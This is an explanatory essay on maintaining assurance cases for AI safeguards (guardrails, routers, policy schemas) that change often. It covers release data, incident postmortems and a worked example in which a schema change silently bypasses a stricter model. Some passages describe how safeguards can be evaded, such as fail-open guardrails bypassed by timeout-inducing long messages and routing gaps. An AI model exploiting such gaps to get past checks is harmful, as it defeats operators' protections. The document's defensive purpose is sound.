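# Assurance cases for AI safeguards that change every week

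## What an assurance case is and what it assumes about change

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The nuclear, rail and defence industries have used safety cases for decades, and some companies that build advanced AI have written them into their safety policies.

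Most of the evidence in an assurance case consists of tests and analyses of a particular version of the system. Suppose a company tests the filter meant to keep its chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the filter blocks 99 of every 100 such requests. The following week the company installs a new filter. The test report is still accurate about the old filter, but nobody yet knows whether the new one blocks as many requests. A reactor's protection system may run for years without a change, but the software that guards an AI service can change every week. A case that takes a month to revise would then never be up to date.

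### Claim, evidence and context

The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an auditable record that uses tangible evidence to make a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim in a given context. "Sound" has its logical meaning here, which is that the conclusion follows from the premises and the premises are all true. So if a premise that was true in March becomes false in April, the argument becomes unsound, even if nobody has edited it.

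The claim is what the case asserts. The evidence is the tests and analyses that support the claim, and the context is the set of assumptions and conditions under which the claim holds. A small example from a nuclear reactor has one line for each:

- Claim: the system that shuts down the reactor responds in under 5 seconds.
- Evidence: an analysis of its code puts the worst-case response at 2.7 seconds.
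- Context: the instruction times that went into the analysis are correct.

The lines come from a longer example in Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). The context is the easiest line to overlook. If engineers fit a different processor, the instruction times may no longer be correct, and so the 2.7 seconds may be wrong too, even though the shutdown code hasn't changed. Kelly and McDermid found that many existing cases left such assumptions unwritten because they were treated as common knowledge, so working out what a change affected took "detective work".

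Under the international standard, an item of evidence has four parts: the document or data itself, the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty (including how far to trust its source), and the assumptions behind it. There is no separate field for the version tested, but the scope is the natural place to record it. Claims can also have limits. One of the standard's examples is a claim that an authentication certificate is valid until a particular date, so an author who expects a claim to expire can state in the claim when it expires.

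Engineers often draw a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A circle holds a reference to evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

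In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), context that an author attaches to a claim applies to the whole branch of argument beneath it. This matters a good deal for change, because a single false assumption near the top of the diagram can undermine dozens of claims that don't mention it. GSN lays out an argument so that readers can challenge it. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the notation's reference text from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), also warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

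### From reactors to AI models

*Safety Cases*, a short critical review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction in the UK to 1965. Researchers at York and at the consultancy Adelard developed the theory in the 1990s, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument. The defence, rail, car and healthcare industries have adopted the method.

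Safety cases are widely used, but whether they work is less clear. Habli and colleagues, who are safety-case researchers, found very little systematic evidence that money spent on a safety case improves safety more than the same money spent on something else. This gap is understandable, since few companies publish their cases and controlled comparisons are expensive, but it means the argument for safety cases rests mostly on plausibility and engineers' experience.

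*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stays close to the older definition. It describes a safety case as a report that argues in an organised way, and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the practice. In the older industries, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly justify deploying a finished model, sometimes for a defined "deployment window", with monitoring afterwards.

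The objection applies directly to change, because a case for a period of deployment contains a prediction, often unwritten, that nothing important will change before the period ends. Some authors state this prediction explicitly. One of the four key claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is that the system will not become significantly less honest during deployment, and the sketch relies on continued training to keep it honest. That claim may be hard to show, but a reviewer can at least see it and ask for evidence.

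### Case, audit and certificate

The people responsible for a system normally write its assurance case. In an audit, someone else checks the argument, the system, or both. A certificate is a statement that a named product or organisation met a named standard, and it has a scope and a period of validity.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, separates the assurance case from its audit. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company as the developer. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and that its parts trace to one another. The resulting report states how far the developer has conformed to the standard but omits the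 contents of the case, so someone who reads only the report can't see the argument that passed inspection.

The distinction between an assurance case, an audit and a certificate matters more when the software keeps changing. An audit describes the case and the system as the auditor found them. A certificate may be valid for years, during which the software it covers can change many times. A reader can look up why today's version should be safe only in the case, and only if someone has kept the case up to date.

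### The duty to keep a case current

Regulators have long required safety cases to be kept up to date. Kelly and McDermid quote the British railway regulations of 1994, under which whoever prepared a safety case "shall revise its contents whenever it is appropriate". They observe that such rules "offer little advice" on how to do this.

Twenty years later, little had changed. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a 2021 systematic review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, examined UL 4600 and ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Both require the case to reflect the current state of the system. Both call for a change impact analysis, which identifies what else a change affects, followed by an update of the case, but neither standard gives concrete techniques for either step. *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016) finds that ISO 26262 also lacks practical guidance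 on how to develop a case or how an assessor should evaluate its argument.

According to UL (2023), a company that offers training and assessment for UL 4600, the case must argue for the safety of "the initial vehicle and each software update". *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, goes further and holds that the argument should not be invalid at any point after deployment.

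Safety engineers update assurance cases by hand, which Cârlan and colleagues call slow, expensive and prone to error. They link poor management of changes to past accidents and vehicle recalls. They also repeat an estimate that changing one line of code in an avionics system costs about a million dollars and takes about a year. That estimate comes from a software-security company's website and deserves some caution, but even if it is ten times too high, nobody could work that way every week. Research has not solved this problem. The review covered 65 papers with 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases, and the reviewers knew of none that dealt with a change in a contextual assumption. When such an assumption changes, an engineer has to recheck every argument that depends on it.

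UL 4600 requires developers to define safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as measurements that reveal when a claim in the case is failing in operation. These indicators are valuable for catching problems on the road, but much less useful before an update, when engineers need to know which existing test results still apply.

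### How a case ages while the system stands still

An assurance case can stop being valid even if nobody touches the system. Kelly and McDermid explain that a safety argument connects requirements, evidence and context, which it has to take as given, and that events outside the case can make any of them out of date. The first version of a case is especially exposed, because its authors usually write it before the system has run and must rely on predictions of how the equipment and its operators will behave.

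Requirements change when regulators learn something. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft and caused an accident, aviation authorities added a rule on inadvertent deployment. An assurance case that was complete under the old rules could then lack a required claim, even though the aircraft had not changed.

Evidence can fail in less obvious ways. A case may rely on an estimate of a component's failure rate, and maintenance records may later show that the actual rate is higher. The tools used to produce the evidence may also be faulty. In the reactor example, Kelly and McDermid suppose that engineers find a flaw in the timing analysis program after the safety argument has been accepted. The reactor's response time hasn't changed, but the analysis no longer supports the figure of 2.7 seconds.

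Changes of context are often the hardest to notice. Some are deliberate, as when the owners of Britain's Magnox reactors wanted to run them beyond the lifetime that the original cases assumed. Others happen gradually, without anyone planning them. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer that warns train drivers of danger. The safety argument assumes, perhaps implicitly, that a driver who hears the buzzer will act on it. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The argument then no longer holds, even though every component still works to specification.

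A legislature can pass a new rule that affects an AI service, users can discover a phrasing that gets past a filter that did well in testing, and people can start asking a homework chatbot for medical advice. The system itself also changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, new data, new tools and changes to the software around the model, and warns that each may invalidate evidence that was gathered once and filed. It calls for a "living safety case", in which every piece of evidence has a timestamp and automatic links back to earlier versions.

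### Guardrails, routers and policy schemas

Much of the software around a model is there to keep the service safe. A guardrail checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block, change or flag them. A router selects which model or set of checks handles a request. A policy schema is the machine-readable list of categories, fields and rules that guardrails and routers use.

A safety case can depend heavily on these components. Feakins and colleagues class guardrails as risk reduction, which developers use when they cannot remove a hazard altogether. For example, if a model has learned some dangerous chemistry from its training data, and training cannot reliably stop it from passing that knowledge on, the claim that the service is safe depends on the guardrail. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI developers by Clymer and colleagues, treats a model and the classifier that monitors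 its outputs as one subsystem, whose risk developers assess as a unit. On that view, a new classifier makes a new subsystem even if the model is the same.

The nerve-agent filter shows how a fault in one component can make several claims wrong. The claim that the chatbot does not help anyone make a nerve agent depends on the guardrail recognising such requests, the router sending them through the guardrail, and both components defining the category "chemical weapons" in the same way. If an update to the router sends one request in twenty down a path with no guardrail, the guardrail itself is unchanged and its test results are still correct. It still blocks 99% of the dangerous requests that reach it. But only 95% of them reach it, so the service blocks about 94%, and the share that gets through rises from 1% to about 6%. If the same guardrail also screens for fraud and for sexual content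 involving minors, the claims about those are wrong as well.

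## How guardrails, routers and policy schemas change

Few companies publish how often they change the safeguards on their services. The open-source tools that many of them build on are easier to track because each release has a public date. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding guardrails to a chatbot. LiteLLM is a gateway, software that passes requests from an organisation's applications to any of more than 100 model providers. It includes guardrails and routers. Guardrails AI is a library of separate checks, called validators, that developers combine.

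### Release counts

NVIDIA released seven versions of NeMo Guardrails in the twelve months to 5 December 2026, or about one every seven weeks. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's notes on GitHub, dates three of them to January, March and May. The latest, 0.25.0, came out on 19 November, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* (2026), which tracks downloads. NVIDIA marked at least four of the seven as containing a breaking change, after which components that relied on the old version no longer work as intended.

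LiteLLM changes much faster. The index in LiteLLM's *Release Notes* (2026) lists 35 releases in the 43 weeks from 6 December 2025 to 3 October 2026, and it omits some. By November the pace had risen again. BerriAI's *litellm 1.110.4* (2026), a package listing from the company that makes LiteLLM, includes 33 finished versions dated 4 to 25 November. That figure overstates the amount of new material, since BerriAI maintains several lines of the software at once and often puts the same fix into each. But new lines started weekly, on 4, 11 and 18 November. Organisations that want fewer changes can stay on the long-term support line, 1.108, though even that line went through 18 versions in three weeks.

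Breaking changes are rarer in LiteLLM and do not come every week. BerriAI flagged them in at least three releases of the year, v1.95.0, v1.99.0 and v1.104.0. The package index DepScope counted 102 versions of Guardrails AI up to April 2026, but that total includes pre-releases and goes back years, so it is a poor measure of the current pace.

Many of these releases change components that matter for safety. Between 28 July and 3 October, nine of LiteLLM's eleven listed releases had a routing change among their highlights. Several of these changes were to the "auto-router", which picks a model for each prompt.

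Operators don't have to install every release. More than half of the NeMo Guardrails downloads that pepy.tech counted in one quarter were of versions older than 0.24.0, although downloads include automated builds and so are a poor guide to what is running. Operators also change their own thresholds, prompts and routing rules, and these changes never appear in any release notes. A service that follows its suppliers closely and tunes its own settings could easily change every week, while a cautious one might go months between updates.

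### What a version number promises

Semantic versioning, a common convention, uses three-part version numbers such as 2.4.1. Developers raise the last part for a fix, the middle part for an addition that leaves existing uses working, and the first part for a breaking change. An engineer should therefore be able to upgrade from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 without changing anything else, but should check that existing uses will still work before upgrading to 3.0.0.

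The convention allows any release numbered below 1.0 to include breaking changes, and NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI are both still below 1.0. LiteLLM is past 1.0, but BerriAI put the three breaking changes above into releases that raised only the middle number. BerriAI may not have meant to follow the convention, but a customer who assumed it did would have upgraded without checking for breaking changes.

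Java developers follow versioning rules more often. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2022) compared successive versions of libraries in Maven Central, the main public repository for Java. Of 119,879 upgrades, 83.4% complied with the rules, and compliance had improved over the years. Most breaking changes were in code that no other project used, and they affected only 7.9% of the projects that depended on the libraries.

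Those numbers are less reassuring for safeguards because the researchers searched for changes to a library's interface, such as a function that had disappeared or now needed a different kind of input. A program can find these changes by comparing code. A retrained classifier may keep the same interface but block fewer dangerous requests, and the upgrade would still count as compatible by this measure.

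The same gap appears in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0. All six breaking changes it lists concern how other software calls the toolkit. For example, code that still uses a removed setting now stops with an error. The changes that matter most for protection are listed among the fixes. The toolkit's newer engine for running checks had counted an unreadable reply from the content-safety model as a successful check. The server had also returned a pass when asked to run checks that could not run on the messages supplied. Both cases now produce an error, but a company that tested an earlier version might have counted some of those passes as evidence of safety.

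The number of changes labelled "breaking" can differ between two sets of notes for the same release. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 list one, while the GitHub notes, as copied by GitPedia, label four, including the removal of LangChain, a widely used library, from the standard installation.

A version number does not always identify one piece of software. According to a note on LiteLLM's *v1.99.0*, BerriAI built the release's two downloadable forms from different versions of the source code, though it expected them to be "functionally the same". They probably were, but a test of one is evidence about the other only if that expectation was right.

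### Changes that raise no error

A change that weakens protection but leaves the service running normally is harder to notice than one that crashes it. In July 2026, an update to LiteLLM broke prompt caching for some customers (LiteLLM, 2026). Answers stayed correct and every request returned a success code. The only symptoms were a higher rate of cache misses and daily spending that doubled or tripled, and the fix took six days. A similar fault in a safeguard could last longer because dangerous answers don't increase spending.

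Ordinary programming faults can leave part of the traffic unchecked. LiteLLM's *Changelog* includes fixes for two such faults. On the affected route, a guardrail on tools had missed tool names longer than 64 characters, and a guardrail from Amazon's Bedrock service had not scanned the system prompt or the results that tools return to a model. Both fixes improve protection, but they also make older test results inaccurate, because a guardrail that reads more text may block more attacks and more harmless requests.

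Retraining a classifier can weaken a guardrail even when the new classifier does just as well on the usual measures. Suppose the classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1, and the guardrail blocks everything above 0.8. In a test with 1,000 dangerous requests, the old classifier scores 990 of them above 0.8, so 10 get through. The new one ranks requests in the same order but scores everything slightly lower, so it scores only 940 above 0.8 and 60 get through. A measure of how well the classifier ranks dangerous requests above harmless ones would be the same for both.

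Someone can produce the same result by changing one digit of the threshold in a configuration file, perhaps because users complained about false alarms. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, NeMo Guardrails has rejected invalid jailbreak detection thresholds when loading the configuration since version 0.21.0. This check can catch a value that makes no sense, but not a valid threshold that is too lenient.

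Some guardrails use a language model as the judge, which makes the policy text part of the program. NeMo Guardrails lets an operator set up several of these checks, each with its own prompt and model. A policy writer who only means to make a sentence clearer might change "instructions for making a weapon" to "detailed instructions for making a weapon", and the judge may then start to allow outlines and hints. The writer can make this change without involving an engineer.

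Schema changes usually cause problems when names no longer match. Fiddler, a company whose guardrails work with NVIDIA's toolkit, renamed an input field from "prompt" to "input" and added a category for role-playing, and NVIDIA updated the toolkit to match. If only one side changes, the result depends on how strict the receiving software is. A strict receiver rejects a request with an unknown field and returns an error, but a lenient one may ignore the field and check an empty text, which will pass. Similarly, if the guardrail reports "role-playing" and the software that acts on its reports recognizes only the old categories, the report may have no effect.

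Routing rules also depend on names. NeMo Guardrails used the name "generate_next_step" for a task in one part of its code and "generate_next_steps" in another, so when an operator assigned a particular model to the task, the setting did not work as intended. NVIDIA fixed the mismatch in version 0.21.0.

LiteLLM had a related fault in February 2026. Its software kept one list of known models for prices and another for access rules, and a reload updated only the first. A customer with permission to use every Anthropic model could not use the newest one, because the access rule still used the old list. The fault blocked legitimate requests for about three hours. If a router had used the old list to decide which models needed extra checks, the new model would have skipped those checks, and probably nobody would have complained. BerriAI has since made some routing faults more visible. From v1.110.0,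 the gateway does not start if the new routing code cannot accept its router configuration.

Every safeguard also needs a rule for what to do when it fails. If the check breaks down or takes too long, a guardrail that "fails closed" blocks the request, and one that "fails open" lets it through. Failing open keeps the service available, and LiteLLM presents the option as a highlight of *v1.83.3-stable*, describing it as a way for guardrail failures to "degrade gracefully instead of blocking the request". If a check times out on 1 request in 200, failing open leaves 0.5% of traffic unchecked. Those requests need not be random, because an attacker who discovers that very long messages cause timeouts can send such messages to avoid the check.

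Suppliers can also change a default for customers who have never touched the setting. In LiteLLM v1.99.0, BerriAI turned on audit logging for enterprise customers who had not chosen either way. That change gave customers more records, but other changes remove a control. LiteLLM v1.94.0, released on 28 July, began to apply each user's personal spending limit to shared team keys, in addition to the team's own limit. Four days later, v1.95.0 reversed this. The claim "no employee can exceed their personal limit" in an assurance case would have been true for less than a week. BerriAI did list the reversal as a breaking change.

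The model behind a safeguard may change while the safeguard's code stays the same. NVIDIA's content-safety models return their verdict as text, which the guardrail has to parse correctly. Version 0.24.1 added support for parsing replies from a newer safety model, Nemotron 3.5. An operator who installed that model while still running a version earlier than 0.24.0 could have encountered the fault described above, in which an unreadable reply counted as a pass. NVIDIA does not report any such case.

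Finally, a safeguard can change because of somebody else's decision. When Guardrails AI released version 0.11.0, it told users that nothing would break when they upgraded. It also scheduled the shutdown of its old validator registry, and of the servers that ran some of the validators, for 6 August 2026. A service that still relied on those servers would lose the checks they ran on that date, without having changed anything itself. Its users would then see errors if it failed closed, or unfiltered answers if it failed open.

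Some outside changes are hostile. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package, 0.10.1. Researchers identified it within about two hours, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package*. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) records a severity of 9.6 out of 10. LiteLLM was attacked in March and again in October. After the March attack, BerriAI stopped all releases for a week and rebuilt its release system from scratch, as it explained in LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. On 21 October the rebuilt system "built, signed and published" a version that stole credentials. The digital signature was genuine, so checking it would have told a customer only that the file came from BerriAI.

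Because of these attacks, a company that installs each release at once is more likely to install a malicious one, but waiting leaves known faults in place for longer.

### Four failures from the operators' own reports

CrowdStrike sells security software that detects attacks on Windows computers. Between software releases, it sends out small files of detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces a crash caused by one of these files to a type of rule introduced in February 2024. The rule type had 21 input fields, but the code that ran these rules supplied only 20 inputs. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the last field. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that tested the 21st field. The program tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed on about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

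CrowdStrike had checked the file before sending it, but the checking program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs, so the file passed. Earlier rules of the same type had never exercised the faulty part, so their success in real use was weaker evidence that the next rule would work than it had seemed.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error at Anthropic. From 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, their later requests were likely to go there too.

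Users got worse answers but no error message. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, and two other faults at about the same time made it harder to diagnose. The routine change of 29 August made an existing mistake many times worse, so someone who reviewed only that change might have found nothing wrong.

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. Its bot-detection system reads a file listing the features that its machine-learning model uses, and the company regenerates this file every few minutes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which caused the query that built the file to return duplicate rows. The file grew past the program's limit of 200 features, the program crashed, and visitors to many sites saw error pages for about three hours.

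Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so sites that blocked bots began to block people. If high scores had indicated bots, the same fault would have let every bot in while the sites appeared to work normally.

None of these three incidents involved a model giving someone dangerous help. Anthropic's comes closest to an AI safety failure, because the faulty component was a router in an AI service, but the harm was poorer answers. CrowdStrike's had serious effects, including disruption to hospitals and airlines, but it and Cloudflare's are analogies for AI safeguards. They are useful because their mechanisms are ordinary. At CrowdStrike, two components used different numbers of fields, and at Cloudflare, a file exceeded a limit that its developers had never expected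 it to reach.

LiteLLM's report of March 2026 describes a guardrail that harmed security. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request along with its verdict, LiteLLM logged all of it, including passwords and keys in readable form, which people with access to the logs could then see. The guardrail could still have blocked the right requests, so a test of its blocking would not have revealed the leak.

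### The example of release 41

A made-up chat service shows how a fault of this kind could weaken an AI safeguard. The service has three safeguards:

- A classifier reads each request and gives it one label from a policy schema with 12 categories.
- A router reads the label. It sends requests with certain labels to a stricter model, which refuses more readily, and everything else to the ordinary model.
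- An output filter reads each answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

Version 7 of the schema has a label called "weapons", and the router has a rule that sends requests with this label to the stricter model. The policy team wants to treat chemical weapons separately from guns and knives, so in release 41 the company moves to version 8, which splits "weapons" into "chemical weapons" and "other weapons". Engineers retrain the classifier to use the new labels, and it does well in tests, but nobody updates the router's rule, which still refers to "weapons".

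After the release, the classifier never produces the label "weapons", so the router's rule for that label never applies. The router has no rule for "chemical weapons", so it sends the request to the ordinary model, as it does for any label without a rule. The classifier has labelled the request correctly and the router has followed its rules, so nothing crashes and the user gets an answer.

To illustrate the damage with invented numbers, suppose 2,000 requests a day concern weapons. The stricter model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 of them, and the ordinary model to 1 in 20. The output filter catches 9 in 10 dangerous answers from either model.

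| | Before release 41 | After release 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers requests about weapons | Stricter | Ordinary |
| Dangerous answers produced per day | 2 | 100 |
| Dangerous answers that reach users per day | 0.2 | 10 |

The output filter works as well as before, but 50 times as many dangerous answers get past it. The old test reports may not reveal the problem, because the router passed its tests with the labels from version 7 and would pass the same tests today. The company followed the spirit of semantic versioning by raising the major version number from 7 to 8 for a breaking change, but the router matched labels without checking which version of the schema they came from.

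## Writing a case whose parts can change separately

In release 41, the policy team split one category in two. If the company's assurance case is a single document, an engineer may have to reread all of it to find the claims that depend on that category. Even a small change then takes more work as the service grows.

Makers of military aircraft had the same problem with their software. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertification rose with the size and complexity of the system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification. The paper was written for the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies that included BAE Systems. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change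 instead. Its approach was to split the case into modules that match the parts of the system, and to write down what each part needs from the others.

### The case for the example service

Before release 41, the chat service's assurance case might contain the claims below. The numbers are invented. A "serious" label marks a category the company considers dangerous, such as "weapons".

| Claim | Support |
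|---|---|
| G0: The service fulfils at most 1 in 1,000 serious harmful requests in any category. | G1, G2 and G3 together |
| G1: The classifier gives a serious label to at least 95% of these requests. | E1: a test on 3,000 prompts, of which the classifier labelled 2,910 correctly |
| G2: Every request with a serious label reaches the stricter model. | E2: an integration test that sends the router a request with each label |
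| G3: The output filter catches at least 90% of the dangerous answers that remain. | E3: a three-week exercise in which a red team, people paid to attack the service, tried to get dangerous answers |

The case also needs some context. As before, the stricter model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 serious requests and the ordinary model to 1 in 20. The classifier and the router both use version 7 of the policy schema. The filter works as well on answers to requests the classifier missed as on any others.

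With this context, G0 follows by arithmetic. Of 100,000 serious requests, the classifier misses at most 5,000, and the ordinary model gives dangerous answers to 250 of those. The other 95,000 go to the stricter model, which gives 95 dangerous answers. The filter catches 90% of these 345 answers, so about 35 reach users. That is 0.35 in 1,000, roughly a third of the limit.

### Modules and contracts

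Kelly (2001) developed the method in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* for aircraft whose functions share a set of computers. Engineers can rearrange the functions in too many ways to write a case for each arrangement. Kelly proposed giving each function its own module of the case. Each module has an interface that lists the claims the module supports, its evidence, its context and what it needs from other modules.

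The interface has to include the context because two modules can each be sound and still contradict each other. One might assume an operating temperature of 10–20°C and the other 20–30°C. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket to show the harm that can follow when engineers reuse a component without declaring such assumptions.

When a claim in one module supports a claim in another, engineers record the link in a safety contract. The contract states what a component guarantees if the components around it meet specified conditions. Suppose the company retrains the classifier but keeps the same labels. Engineers rerun E1, and if the new classifier still labels at least 95% of serious requests, they can leave the router's module unchanged, because the contract lists everything that module needs from the classifier.

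Kelly calls this a local change. Release 41 is a non-local change, because it affects the modules for the schema, the classifier and the router. An architectural change, such as moving all the company's safeguards to a new language model, affects most of the case. Kelly recommends listing the likely changes in advance and checking how far each would spread through the proposed modules. A company that expects to edit its categories every month should look for a design that keeps those edits local.

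The Industrial Avionics Working Group tried the method on the mission computer of an aircraft that Britain's Ministry of Defence was buying from BAE Systems. Engineers wrote a modular software case alongside the conventional one, so the experiment posed little risk to the project. The trial showed that they could write such a case for a real system. But Fenn and colleagues reported no measured savings, and the group's procedure for updating a case after a change was still immature. They also warned that the extra work may not be worthwhile for a small system.

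The trial did lead to a better form of contract. Kelly had proposed recording each contract in a table. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the table showed which claims matched but had no place for the reasoning that connected them. They therefore made each contract a small module with its own argument. The claim that needs support refers to the contract, and only the contract refers to the supporting module, so engineers can replace that module without editing the claim. Goal Structuring Notation now has symbols for modules and contracts, as Wei, Foster and colleagues describe in *ACCESS* (2024).

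A contract also has to include any limits that appear only deep in the supporting argument. In one of the group's examples, a module claims that the computer keeps applications apart, but a note further down restricts this claim to two partitions. Similarly, E2 might cover only typed messages. If the company later adds voice messages, a contract that omits this limit would make G2 look better supported than it is.

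### The contract between schema and router

A contract for the part of the service that failed in release 41 could look like this:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Parties | Policy schema and router |
| Router's guarantee | Every request with a serious label reaches the stricter model (G2). |
| Condition | The router has a rule for every serious label in the schema that the classifier uses. |
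| Schema's guarantee | A label keeps its name and meaning until the schema's major version number changes. |
| Shared context | Schema version 7 |
| Reasoning | The router looks up each label by name and sends any label without a rule to the ordinary model. |

After release 41, the router has no rule for "chemical weapons" or "other weapons", so the condition is false and the contract no longer supports G2. G0 then fails too, because 10 of the 2,000 daily requests about weapons end in a dangerous answer, five times the limit.

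The schema's guarantee still holds because the policy team raised the major version number, so a reviewer who looked only at the schema would miss the fault. Anyone who compared the list of labels with the list of routing rules would find it in minutes, without running a model. The contract specifies which lists to compare, but this helps only if someone compares them at every release.

A different contract could have made the release harmless. Kelly advises engineers to specify the result one module needs from another and leave out the mechanism. The router has to separate serious requests from the rest, and matching category names is only one way to do that. Suppose each label had a field marked "serious" or "not serious", and the router used only that field. The policy team could then split "weapons" without affecting the router. Someone could still fill in the field wrongly, but reviewers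 would have only one entry to check for each new label.

### Separating what lasts from what changes

In Kelly's example of a case for shared aircraft computers, only three of the 13 modules depend on which applications the aircraft runs. Ideally, engineers would write the other ten once and reuse them for every set of applications. In the chat service, G0 and the reasoning that connects it to G1, G2 and G3 could stay the same for years. Test results, thresholds and lists of labels change often, so they belong at the bottom of the case, where engineers can replace them without rewriting the claims above.

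Engineers can also word the claims so that they stay true after small changes. Kelly recommends stating the minimum acceptable performance instead of the performance engineers hope for. The threshold in G1 is 95%, although the classifier scored 97% in E1. If the threshold were 97%, a new classifier that scored 96% would break the contract, even though the service would still be well within the limit in G0.

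Someone has to decide how low each threshold can go. *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts* (Jaradat, 2015) noted that researchers had written a good deal about using contracts but little about deriving them. It proposed applying sensitivity analysis to a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The analysis shows how much worse each part can get before the system misses its target, and engineers record the results in contracts.

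In the example, G0 would still hold if the classifier missed 18% of serious requests instead of 5%, or if the filter caught 72% of dangerous answers instead of 90%. But if both happened, nearly 3 in 1,000 requests would succeed. Each limit assumes that the other parts stay as they are, so the company can't let every team use up the whole margin.

*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) extended the idea to systems in operation. Jaradat's method compares the thresholds in the contracts with data from the running system to detect when the system's behaviour no longer matches the design assumptions. He described contracts as promising, based on preliminary findings.

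If the argument is written as a template with blanks, a program can fill in some of the details that change. For G2, the program might generate the claim "requests labelled X reach the stricter model" once for each serious label in the current schema. Before release 41, it would have removed the claim about "weapons" and added claims about "chemical weapons" and "other weapons", and engineers would have seen that neither new claim had any evidence.

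*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) defines such templates mathematically. A template consists of the claim to support, a rule that generates smaller claims, and a correctness condition. The template is valid if, whenever the condition holds, the smaller claims together imply the larger one. For a template that goes through a list, the condition is that the list matches the one in the main claim. A template filled with the labels of version 7 would therefore fail the condition once the classifier moved to version 8.

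### One case for many versions of a service

A company may run several versions of a service at once, with different features for different customers. Engineers call these versions together a product line. Twenty features that customers can turn on or off independently would give more than a million versions, too many to write a separate case for each.

Murphy and colleagues maintain a single case for the whole family. Each claim has a condition stating which versions it applies to. After a change, their method labels each part of the case "reuse", "revise" or "recheck", and a part's label can differ between versions. "Reuse" means the part still holds, "revise" means it lacks support, and "recheck" means the method can't establish either. They prove that if the old case was sound, a main claim labeled "reuse" still has full support.

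The researchers tried the method on part of a case for a family of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The main claim was that a pump stops delivering the drug when an alarm goes off. They then changed the visual display and added a feature that lets users program the infusion rate, which increased the number of versions from 20 to 25. The assurance for existing pumps without a display remained fully valid. For existing pumps with a display, the method marked particular pieces of evidence for rechecking. The programmable pumps needed new argument and evidence because the new feature came with an alarm that the case did not cover.

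The manufacturer could then release the update for the unaffected pumps and hold it back for the others. A chat company could do the same. If its version for schools sends every request to the stricter model, the router's fault in release 41 does not affect that version, and the company could update it while engineers repair the main one.

The proof covers the logic of the case and assumes that someone can decide whether each piece of evidence supports its claim. For a formal model of a pump, a program can sometimes do this by comparing the old and new designs. But comparing the old and new weights of a retrained classifier reveals little about which requests it will miss, so engineers would usually have to rerun E1. The pump example is also small, and the researchers designed it themselves. They call for trials with industry.

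### Arguing for the release or for the release process

G0 is a claim about one release. The company could instead claim that its release process lets only safe releases through.

An argument about the release covers the software that people will use. E1 and E2 test the exact classifier and router about to go live, so reviewers don't have to trust that staff followed a procedure. *Safe Continuous Deployment (CD) in the Automotive Industry* (Sivencrona, 2025) describes a plan of this kind at Volvo Cars. Engineers would produce a valid safety case for every candidate release and plan the tests and arguments several releases ahead, so that evidence gathered for one release also supports later ones.

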